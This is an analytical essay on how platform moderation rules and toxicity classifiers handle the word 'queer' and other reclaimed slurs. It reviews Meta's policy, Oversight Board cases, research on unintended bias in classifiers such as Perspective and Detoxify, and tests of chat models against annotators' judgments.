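Meta tells its reviewers to allow a listed slur when people clearly use it about themselves, use it in an explicitly positive way, mean something else by it, or discuss, report or condemn it. These exceptions cover the joke about the pastor, the man who reports what someone called his brother, and the engine's queer noise. It is less clear that they cover a neighbour's "She runs the queer book club", which is neither about the speaker nor explicitly positive. The philosophers disagreed about whether "queer" has a different meaning there.

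Meta tells reviewers to "err towards considering the content violating" when they lack context and see no permitted use. This disadvantages reclaimed use, which is often a single line between people who already know each other.

Meta's account does not include its word lists, so readers cannot tell from it whether "queer" is on any of them. In the Arabic words case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it audits the lists and how it decides which market's list to apply when a post comes from one region but concerns another.

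The lists serve Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It defines a slur as a word that inherently excludes and intimidates people because of, for instance, their sexual orientation. The policy allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta "may remove content". This exception is difficult to reconcile with the definition, because if a word inherently intimidates people, it is hard to see how a clear intention stops it from doing so. Meta permits no slurs in advertisements, even in contexts where an ordinary post could contain them.

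In January 2025 Meta loosened other parts of the policy, which now permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". The Intercept (2025) published training material that listed "Gays are freaks" as an example of a newly acceptable post. So a stranger may tell gay people that they are abnormal, which is roughly what "queer" has always meant as an insult, while a gay man who uses a reclaimed slur must make his intention clear. A word list does not help against the stranger's remark. Someone who favours flagging could answer that this is a reason to keep the lists, since a ban on particular words at least stays in force when a company relaxes its rules about ideas.

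### Posts that Meta removed by mistake

The exception for self-reference fails repeatedly in the Oversight Board's cases. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, though Out notes that the Board's funding comes from a trust Meta created.

The Arabic words case began in November 2021, when an Instagram account about "queer narratives in Arabic history and popular culture" posted pictures of words that people use against effeminate men. Meta removed the post even though an exception in its own policy covered it. The Oversight Board overturned the removal and told Meta to be especially alert to this kind of mistake. It added that Meta must consider how enforcement affects particular marginalized groups, not only how well it enforces the policy as a whole.

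Similar mistakes continued. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) concerns an American performer who posted a video of a drag act and used a form of the f-word for themselves in the caption. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) concerns a set of images from Brazil about older women whose long relationships people had passed off as close friendships. Two of the images contained a reclaimed slur for lesbians. In that case, the Oversight Board cited Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception.

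Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more posts, all from between April and November 2025, that the Board dealt with together in June 2026. In a podcast clip from Greece, a transgender drag queen used a Greek equivalent of the f-word about themselves. In a video from Berlin, a Turkish-speaking gay man used a Turkish equivalent about himself. The other three posts, from Ecuador, the United States and India, involved words about race, ethnicity and caste. Meta had removed all five posts but restored them after the Board brought the appeals to its attention.

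None of these cases is about "queer", and they cannot show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board issues summary decisions of this kind only where Meta has already admitted an error. They do show that the same mistake was still happening more than three years after the Board's warning. They also weaken the argument that a flag is harmless because somebody will review it. Meta says that it removed each post "upon initial review" but does not say whether a person or a program did the review. Either way, the review did not catch the false alarm.

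Sulmicelli points out that, besides removing posts, platforms use automation to demote them, label them or stop them earning money, and gives some older examples. In 2017 Twitter users found that they could not search for "gay", "bisexual" or "trans". Twitter explained that it had been using an out-of-date list of terms that often appear alongside adult content. In 2019 five YouTube creators sued YouTube, alleging that it hid videos or cut off their advertising income because their titles contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian". YouTube replied that it had no list of LGBTQ words, that it used machine learning, and that "sometimes the systems get it wrong". A court dismissed the case because the First Amendment does not bind private companies, without deciding whether the allegation was true.

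The two replies support the argument by defenders of word lists that a list is easier to inspect. Twitter could name the cause of its mistake, while YouTube could only concede that mistakes happen.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

A classifier can produce the same false alarms without a word list if it learns from its training comments that certain words tend to appear in abuse. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, looked for this in Perspective, Google's classifier. They drew on research into "mock impoliteness", the friendly trading of insults, which linguists describe as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. A program that doesn't distinguish these insults from hostile ones will score both as abuse.

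The researchers compared prominent American drag queens from the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* with white nationalists from HuffPost's list of 62 Twitter users. They ran both groups' tweets through Perspective, then single words without context. Sulmicelli reports that the analysis covered 114,000 tweets and produced these scores.

| What Perspective scored | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| Drag queens' accounts | about 17% to 38% |
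| White nationalists' accounts | 21% to 29% |
| "gay" on its own | 76% |
| "lesbian" on its own | 61% |
| "queer" on its own | 51% |

Perspective therefore rated a considerable number of drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. This can happen because someone can argue for an all-white country without using offensive words, while a drag queen may greet a friend with a common insult for women, which Perspective gave a toxicity score of 98 per cent when it scored the word by itself. Dias Oliva and colleagues also read tweets manually and found cases where Perspective failed to account for an offensive word having a different meaning between LGBTQ people.

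The account scores are averages over many tweets, so they give little indication of how many tweets a platform would have removed. An average of 38 per cent could mean that every tweet scored 0.38, in which case a threshold of 0.8 would flag none of them. It could also mean that 38 tweets in 100 scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, in which case the same threshold would flag those 38. The study also doesn't show that any platform removed a drag queen's tweet because of Perspective.

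The single-word scores are easier to interpret because no other words affect them, though people seldom post "queer" and nothing else. At 51 per cent, "queer" alone would just pass a threshold of 0.5. The other words in "The queer film society meets on Tuesdays" would presumably lower the score, while those in a drag queen's tweet full of mock insults would raise it.

These figures describe one classifier as it worked in 2021 or earlier, so quoting them as scores for current systems would be misleading.

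### Non-binary people on Twitter

Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, compared ordinary Twitter users grouped by the pronouns in their profiles. They sorted 4,051 people into eight groups and collected nearly 3.9 million of their tweets. They scored the tweets with Detoxify, an open-source classifier whose makers had tried to reduce the kind of bias researchers had found in Perspective, and counted any tweet scoring above 0.9 as highly toxic.

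The share of highly toxic tweets was 2.4 per cent for users who listed only "she", 2.8 per cent for those who listed only "he", 4.1 per cent for "they", and 5.9 per cent for those who listed "he", "they" and "xe", the smallest group. (The text of the paper puts every group below 1 per cent, which does not match its table.) The typical tweet in every group scored close to zero, so the difference lies in a small minority of tweets.

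Swearing does not explain the difference, since about 17 per cent of the tweets by "he" and "she" users contained profanity, compared with 14 to 15 per cent in the other groups. Dorn and colleagues suggest that the classifier mistakes the way LGBTQ people talk for abuse, and cite the drag queen study in support.

The study did not test this hypothesis, though it is reasonable. The researchers found harmless tweets among the flagged ones they read, including a complaint about ladybirds that contained swearing and scored 0.998. They did not have people judge a proper sample, so the share of false positives is unknown. Other explanations are possible. The non-binary groups also received more toxic replies, and people under attack may answer in kind or quote what others have called them. One flagged tweet, from a user with binary pronouns, reported a death threat and quoted the slurs in it.

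The university's own news story, *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024), goes further, claiming that moderation algorithms frequently flag non-binary people's posts as more toxic "even when they contain no harmful content". Dorn's follow-up, a test set of reclaimed slurs called QueerReclaimLex, added the human judgments needed to make that claim.

### Has AI begun to block the word?

In *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (October 2026), the LGBTQ newsletter QueerAF makes the much stronger claim that AI systems "have started blocking" the word "queer" because of its past as an insult, even though LGBTQ people have reclaimed it.

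The sentence names no system, company or date, and gives no example or link. The next sentence links to an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, but for a broader point, that AI learns from past data and so makes LGBTQ people less visible. Earlier, QueerAF links to and quotes a paper by the group Queer in AI on the mismatch between AI's narrow categories and people's identities. QueerAF cites neither source for the claim about blocking. A few paragraphs later it adds that platforms have censored such words for years, which is hard to reconcile with "started".

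Other warnings from 2026 are vaguer and have the same gap. *GLAAD Warns AI Could Amplify LGBTQ Bias* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that the American advocacy group GLAAD expects systems with no grasp of context to block too much legitimate LGBTQ content, but the article gives no counts.

QueerAF's claim is therefore unsupported, though there is evidence for weaker claims. An old version of Perspective gave the bare word a middling score, and Meta was still removing other reclaimed words by mistake in 2025. QueerAF's explanation, that the word has a history as a slur, is also doubtful. That history should have led Perspective to score "queer" well above "gay" and "lesbian", but "queer" scored lowest of the three. The scores more likely reflect how often each word appeared in abusive training comments. Anyone with access to a moderation system could test QueerAF's claim by submitting a few hundred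 harmless posts that contain "queer" and counting how many the system blocks.

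## The view that the word is a neutral identity term

The sentence "The queer film society meets on Tuesdays" names a group without insulting anyone. Researchers who study "unintended bias" conclude that a classifier should give it the same score as a sentence about the Catholic film society. They know that people use "queer" as an insult, but they expect the rest of the sentence to make the insult clear, as in "Get out of our park, you queers". They think that the word alone should not change a score.

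Much of this research comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective. Early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, and Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) set out to explain why in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They define unintended bias narrowly, as a model performing better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. Whether this bias makes a website unfair depends on how the website uses the scores. If a model scores every comment containing "gay" too high, a site that deletes high-scoring comments will silence people who talk about being gay. But a site whose moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, will publish those people's comments before everyone else's.

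### What a classifier learned from about 77 comments

Dixon and colleagues trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise. The researchers listed 51 identity terms and counted how often they occurred. The last column here divides the first percentage by the second.

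| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| "queer" | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| "homosexual" | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| "lesbian" | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| "heterosexual" | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

In absolute terms these numbers are tiny. A share of 0.06 per cent comes to about 77 comments containing "queer". In the test set, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic, and if the same was true of the training set, about 37 of the 77 were toxic. (The percentages are rounded, so the counts are approximate.)

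A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the labels. In this training data, about half of the comments containing "queer" were labelled toxic, compared with one in ten overall, so the classifier improved its predictions by raising the score whenever the word appeared. It could have learned which neighbouring words distinguish toxic uses from harmless ones, but with only 40 or so harmless examples, ignoring those words added little to its error. Toxic comments also tend to be short, which further raised the score of short harmless comments such as "I'm queer".

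One could object that the classifier was right, because if half the comments containing "queer" are toxic, the word is evidence of toxicity and ignoring it will lead to more mistakes. The best answer is that the proportion holds only for Wikipedia's talk pages at the time. It would presumably be close to zero on the film society's own forum, so a classifier that applies Wikipedia's proportion there will overestimate toxicity, which harms people who call themselves queer. This answer works well for a company that offers one classifier to thousands of sites, but less well for a site that trains a classifier on its own comments.

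### Adding harmless examples

If a shortage of harmless examples caused the problem, adding more should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the identity terms that were most over-represented in toxic comments. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and when they labelled 1,000 to check, 99.5 per cent were. For each term, they added enough passages to the training data to bring its toxic share down to that of the whole dataset, separately for short and long comments. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages added instead.

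To test the result they wrote sentence templates and put each identity term into them, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless, and "[Term] people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, the terms themselves must cause any difference in error rates. The researchers computed the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags, for all terms together and for each one separately, and added up the differences:

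false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall rate − rate for the term|

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the added passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, in the control. (Fifty-one differences of at most 1 cannot add up to 74, so the totals must be on another scale, perhaps because they pool the ten training runs of each model. Only the relative change matters here.) The repair took little work and barely changed performance on ordinary comments, but it removed less than a third of the disparity. The paper plots the rate for each term without printing the values, so it gives no exact figure for "queer" before or after the repair.

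The templates also favour the neutral view because their toxic sentences are toxic whichever term is inserted. "I hate all accountants" is hostile too, and no template is insulting because of the term itself. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on the templates and still label "You queer" as non-toxic.

### Measuring a shift in scores

False positive rates depend on the threshold, which each website chooses. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) avoid this dependence by using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. They separate comments that mention a group (the "subgroup") from all others (the "background") and compute AUC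 on three combinations. "Positive" here means harmful.

- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless comments that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot recognize abuse within those comments.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful comments that do not mention the group with harmless ones that do. A low value means that the group's harmless comments are likely to become false positives.
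- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that do not mention the group with harmful ones that do. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss abuse of the group.

Here are six invented comments with invented scores. The subgroup consists of the comments that contain "queer".

| Comment | Subgroup? | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The queer film society meets on Tuesdays." | Yes | No | 0.55 |
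| "My sister is queer and so am I." | Yes | No | 0.35 |
| "Get out of our park, you queers." | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| "The bus was late again." | No | No | 0.05 |
| "You are a worthless idiot." | No | Yes | 0.95 |
| "Nobody here can stand you." | No | Yes | 0.45 |

For BPSN AUC, the harmful background comments score 0.95 and 0.45, and the harmless comments with "queer" score 0.55 and 0.35. The harmful comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, "Nobody here can stand you" scores below the comment about the film society, so no threshold can catch the first without also flagging the second. The other two measures are both 1, because the threat in the park scores higher than both harmless comments with "queer" and the complaint about the bus. This classifier can therefore tell abuse from harmless talk among comments with "queer", but it scores the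 harmless ones too high compared with comments without the word.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Jigsaw had built the sixth with added harmless examples. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". For "queer" it fell from 0.99 to 0.98. The word had never been one of the model's worst cases, so its score had almost no room to rise.

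A further measure, the negative average equality gap, detects smaller shifts. It reflects how often a harmless sentence with the term scores higher than a harmless sentence without it, and runs from −0.5 (never) through 0 (half the time) to 0.5 (always). For "queer" it rose from 0.28 to 0.38, so harmless sentences with the word scored higher 88 per cent of the time, up from 78. The repaired model thus gave harmless uses of the word higher scores, though seldom above those of real abuse. A site with a low threshold might notice the change, but one with a high threshold would not.

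The same paper introduced a set of 1.8 million real comments. Raters labeled 450,000 of them with the groups they mentioned, including in phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. The sixth model did better than the first for most groups on short comments, but there was much less change across all comments. The raters' list had no separate entry for queer people, so the real comments give no result for the word.

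### Swapping the word

Another way to test a classifier is to change one identity term and see whether the score moves. This is a counterfactual swap. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They call a classifier fair in this sense if no swap changes the score by more than a small amount ε:

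|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the score of the original comment and f(x′) is its score after the swap. They tried three ways to train a classifier that meets the condition. "Blindness" replaces every identity term with the same marker, so the classifier knows that the comment names some group but not which one. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with the same labels as the originals. Logit pairing leaves the comments alone and adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

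total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|

The function g gives the classifier's raw output before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty for a difference.

| Training method | Score with "gay" | Score with "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

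Blindness meets the condition perfectly because it gives both sentences the same score, but that score is above the 0.5 threshold, so both are flagged and the film society is no better off. Logit pairing gives people who hold the neutral view the result they want, with almost no loss of overall performance. But it needs a list of identity terms, and it hardly helps words that are not on the list. For terms that Garg and colleagues held back from training, the average gap on harmless comments fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. Anyone who protects words this way has to keep the list up to date, as the people who maintain Meta's slur lists do.

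### Deleting the word and its neighbours

In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) tested whether hiding identity terms during training would stop them from misleading a classifier. They trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments with the terms blanked out, but this did not reduce false positives. On template sentences, the average false positive rate across terms was 7.69 per cent, compared with 7.31 per cent when the terms were left in.

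They suspected that other words were acting as proxies for the missing ones. BERT learns from ordinary text by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so before it is trained on labelled comments, it already associates "gay" with the words that tend to appear near it. If those words are frequent in toxic comments, the classifier can learn to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity even if the word never appears in the labelled comments.

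Their method, D-BIAS, blanks out the neighbours too. It finds them with pointwise mutual information, the measure that Dodge and colleagues used to study deleted web pages, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Any word whose association with an identity term reaches a chosen cutoff disappears from the training comments. The average false positive rate fell to 1.81 per cent. The untreated classifier had flagged every harmless template sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual", and D-BIAS cut the rate for both by more than 60 per cent. (For "gay" the paper gives the final rate as 38 per cent in the text and about 18 per cent in a caption.)

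The effects are smaller on real comments. The untreated classifier wrongly flagged 8.2 per cent of harmless comments containing "homosexual", rather than 100 per cent, and D-BIAS reduced this to 3.5 per cent. Template sentences are so short that the classifier has little to go on besides the identity term, so they exaggerate both the error rate and how much D-BIAS reduces it.

"Queer" poses a more serious problem for D-BIAS. The words that Panda and colleagues found most closely associated with it include "gender-binary", "heteronormative", "insane" and three swear words. A reader would use these words to tell a discussion of queer studies from an insult. If D-BIAS hides them, the classifier wrongly flags fewer texts partly because it has less chance to learn the difference. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that "gay" can be an identity term or an insult, and that their method does not easily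 allow for this.

### "You queer" and "you straight"

The view that "queer" should never change a classifier's score is false, because sometimes the word itself is the insult. "You queer", shouted across a street, is abuse. Swapping in "straight" produces "You straight", which is barely English. A classifier that gives both phrases the same score must either miss the first or flag the second. It can detect the insult only from the word "queer", since the only other word is "you".

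Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which they call an asymmetric counterfactual. They warn that requiring equal scores in such cases can hurt the more vulnerable group, so they propose requiring equality only for comments that raters have labelled as harmless. This restriction is sensible because the word itself makes a comment worse only in derogatory use. In identity use, reclaimed use, mention and the old sense "odd", the comment deserves a low score with or without the word.

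Limiting the penalty to harmless comments was meant to leave the classifier free to score toxic ones differently, but it failed in testing. The average gap between swapped versions of toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as if the penalty had applied to every comment. This happened because training made the vectors for identity terms more alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.25 in the untreated classifier and 0.81 after training with a stronger penalty on harmless comments alone. "Gay" and "straight" had become near-synonyms, even when one of them was used as an insult.

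Garg and colleagues compared the untreated classifier to the one that had the strongest penalty applied to all comments. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the treated classifier missed 83 that the untreated one had caught, and caught 20 that the untreated one had missed. One author judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, were asymmetric, so most of the losses had some other cause, but none of the 20 gains were asymmetric.

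This was a small classifier from 2018. A transformer computes a new vector for "queer" in each sentence, and could perhaps learn to ignore the word in a notice about films but react to it after "you". But raters still have to label the training comments as harmless or not, and if they mistake the joke about the pastor for abuse, the restricted rule won't protect it.

### What audits of moderation services found

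Research on unintended bias was already well known when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. The audit used more than five million queries, sent between March and August 2024. One test used 34 pairs of neutral terms, swapping one term for the other in Jigsaw's templates and in real posts. In every service, LGBTQ terms raised scores more than terms for any other group did. On average, a sentence with "gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart about the dominant group, while the broader LGBTQ label added only 0.05. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

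The evidence on "queer" itself comes from another test, in which the researchers took harmless sentences that a service had flagged and hid different combinations of words to estimate how much each word had contributed to the score. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements about minorities, "queer" was among the five words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives. But Perspective flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless sentences in that collection, or about 47.

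Perspective also missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences from ToxiGen, while Amazon's service missed 52 per cent and OpenAI's missed 33 per cent. ToxiGen contains a lot of hate that avoids slurs, and the services did badly when a sentence had no familiar identity term. This supports the neutral view against the argument that false alarms are necessary for safety, because a classifier that relies on the names of groups will misjudge harmless posts and also miss politely worded hate.

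But fixing how the services respond to group names would still leave many false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 false alarms and sorted them by apparent cause. Neutral sentences in which only the group's name had raised the score made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's errors but 6 per cent of Perspective's. Other errors involved slurs, dialect, replies to hate speech and descriptive statements. The flagged harmless sentences containing "queer" included reclaimed uses and replies to bigots, where the surrounding words can also look hostile.

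A list of identity terms would also miss problems caused by slang. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 harmless examples of LGBTQ slang from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. Hate speech detectors rated terms from African American and Latin American communities as more toxic than the rest.

### The end of Perspective

Most of the figures in this debate are about Perspective, a service that is about to close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that customers will get no help moving to another service. Jigsaw is closing it, it says, because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including comments on the *New York Times* website.

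*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and its criticisms of the service help to explain why the bias was so hard to identify precisely. Perspective scored each text without information about the author or the conversation, and considered only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw had scaled the scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic, so they did not correspond to any real frequency of harm.

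Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 had gone from toxic to harmless and 232 from harmless to toxic, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. Outsiders could measure how the service treated identity terms in a given month, but without the training data they could not explain the result or tell whether it would hold a year later. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. After December, researchers will still be able to look up its scores for the comments in that set that contain "queer", but they will not be able to score new sentences.

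Many platforms are replacing such classifiers with language models that follow a written policy. In principle this suits the neutral view, since a platform can write in its policy that "queer" is an ordinary name for a group instead of collecting thousands of harmless examples. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation models and four general-purpose ones on 300 posts containing three other slurs. Members of the targeted groups had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with those labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a model designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

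They also added a line to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimate that a post broke the rules fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma classified more reclaimed posts correctly mainly because its scores fell for both kinds of post. Declaring "queer" a neutral term in the policy might likewise lower the score for the threat in the park along with that for the film society.

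## The view that speaker and use decide

Moderation software could spare harmless posts without also excusing abuse if it could account for who was speaking and how they were using the word. Suppose someone comments "Look at these queers" under a photograph of four people at a Pride march. The comment is a joke among friends if one of the four wrote it, but probably an insult if a stranger did. A program that uses only the text will classify the comment the same way in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong.

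Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, say that the targets of "queer" have reclaimed it but that it still offends when outsiders use it. They mention this in passing and cite a study of the n-word. The claim fits reclaimed use but not identity use, because outsiders can also use the word that way without offending.

Their experiment was about African American English, but it tested an assumption behind this view, that people label a text differently when they know something about its author. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, others also saw which dialect a program had detected in it, and the researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the text answered that the tweet could offend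 someone 42.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 33.1 per cent among those who saw the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those asked to consider race.

This suggests that when annotators aren't told who wrote a text, they make assumptions about the author. It doesn't prove that the extra information made the labels more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

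### Offensive speech as resistance

Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), researchers at Google and DeepMind, make the fullest argument for taking the speaker into account in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*. They discuss the mock insults of drag queens, which Perspective had scored as toxic. They argue that offensiveness depends on the relationships among four parties and is not a property of words. The four are the speaker, the person addressed, the people the words are about, and anyone else who sees them. The friend's and the stranger's comments under the Pride photograph have different speakers, so the speaker's relationships to the other three parties also differ.

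Díaz and colleagues also argue that mock insults can be useful. Drag queens who trade slurs among people who wish them well get used to the words that hostile strangers will use against them. The linguist Sean McKinnon calls this building a thick skin. Díaz and colleagues compare it to the practice of the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who used insults to attack conventions they thought foolish and trained themselves to bear hardship. Diogenes, the best known of them, rolled in hot sand and in winter embraced statues covered with snow. The comparison is imperfect, because Diogenes chose his hardships, whereas drag queens prepare for ones that other people impose. Still, if mock insults help people to cope, a platform that deletes them takes away some of that help.

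Deciding which insults deserve this protection is harder. Belonging to the same group is not enough, because a newcomer to drag may take a mock insult for malice. Mutual consent is not enough either, since two homophobes can agree to trade slurs about gay people. Díaz and colleagues therefore consider how the language affects both the people in the conversation and others in the group who may come across it. They hold that the "verifiable absence of harm" is enough to allow offensive language.

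A platform could rarely verify that. In the Polish experiments on overheard slurs, gay participants' mood fell even when they believed the speakers were at a pride parade. Many reclaimed uses probably leave somebody a little worse off, and the standard gives no answer for those cases. A platform would have to weigh the passer-by's discomfort against the value of the exchange to the people in it. Díaz and colleagues call the question of how to do this "murky" and leave it open.

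### A test made from real tweets

*Accounting for Offensive Speech* contains no measurements. Two years later, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) provided some. Dorn, who also led the study of Twitter users' pronouns, and her colleagues built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex from 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets that contained a slur and did not seem derogatory but still got a high toxicity score from Detoxify. They then replaced the slur with a blank to make templates from tweets such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker".

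The researchers made 872 sentences by filling the blank in each of 109 templates with eight words in turn: "queer", the f-word, an insult for lesbians, and five words for transgender people or for men who seem feminine. They recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators through Queer in AI, a group of LGBTQ researchers. Two annotators judged each sentence twice, first assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets, then assuming that the author did not. They could answer "harmful", "harmless" or "uncertain", and they also marked whether the text itself implied that its author belonged to the group. The researchers dropped 88 sentences that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless.

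The annotators judged 15.5 per cent of the sentences harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4 per cent harmful if the author was an outsider. The wording was the same, so the supposed author must account for nearly all of the gap.

Some of this result, however, follows from the annotators' instructions. The definition of "harmful" lists nine things that count if an out-group member does them, including using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and stereotyping one. Only two things count no matter who does them: making someone reasonably fear injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. A gay man who attacked other gay men with a slur would not meet the definition unless he also did one of those two things. The definition therefore partly determines the 15.5 per cent figure. The 82.4 per cent figure still reflects the annotators' judgment, because they had to decide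 whether an outsider's use was pejorative.

### Twelve kinds of use

Two of the annotators, who had backgrounds in computational linguistics, also recorded what the speaker was doing with the slur, choosing one or more of twelve categories. The last two columns show where the category made a notable difference to the judgments of harm.

| Category | What the speaker does | In-group author | Outsider |
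|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Recalls a time when someone used the slur | Never harmful | Harmful less often |
| Quote | Quotes or paraphrases someone | | Harmful less often |
| Discussion of slur | Talks about the word and who may use it | | Harmful less often |
| Discussion of identity | Talks about life within the group | | Harmful less often |
| Counter speech | Answers abuse | | Harmful less often |
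| Self label | Applies the slur to themselves | | |
| Other label | Applies it to another person | Harmful more often | |
| Group label | Applies it to a group | Harmful more often | |
| Sarcasm | Uses it ironically | Harmful more often | |
| Reclamation | Uses it to give power to the targeted group | | |
| Sexualization | Uses it in a sexual sense | Never harmful | |
| Neologism | Makes a new word or part of speech from it | | |

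(For sexualization, the paper prints the definition of self label a second time, evidently by mistake, so the wording here is an approximation.)

The pattern supports the view's second claim, that use matters as well as speaker. In-group authors' use of the word was problematic mainly when they applied it to somebody else. Outsiders' use was least problematic when they were reporting, discussing or objecting to the word, and much of that is mention rather than use.

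The categories are less useful for separating reclaimed use from identity use. The annotators classed one template, which says that friendships between generations of the targeted group are important, as both discussion of identity and reclamation. The sentence is defiant when the blank is filled with the f-slur, but with "queer" it is a plain identity use that could appear in a newsletter.

### What five classifiers did with the sentences

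Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three chat models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). All five are now old, so the results describe past systems, but nobody has tested the view in as much detail since.

The chat models received three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt gave the definition of harm and the post. The second added a sentence about the author, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The third also included four worked examples, each with a post, its author's group, a score and the reasoning behind the score. This technique is known as chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the F1 for each model and prompt.

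| Model | In-group: plain | In-group: author given | In-group: with examples | Outsider: plain | Outsider: author given | Outsider: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

An F1 of 0.30 is hard to picture, so it helps to work out what GPT-3.5 did to get it. With the plain prompt and the in-group labels, its precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.97. There were 752 sentences in this test. If 15.5 per cent were harmful, that is about 117, and GPT-3.5 caught 97 per cent of them, or 113. Dividing 113 by the precision gives the number of sentences it flagged:

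113 / 0.18 ≈ 628 flagged sentences

It therefore flagged 628 of 752 posts, or about five in six. About 515 of the flagged posts were harmless, which is four fifths of all the harmless posts. A program that flagged every post would have had an F1 of 0.27.

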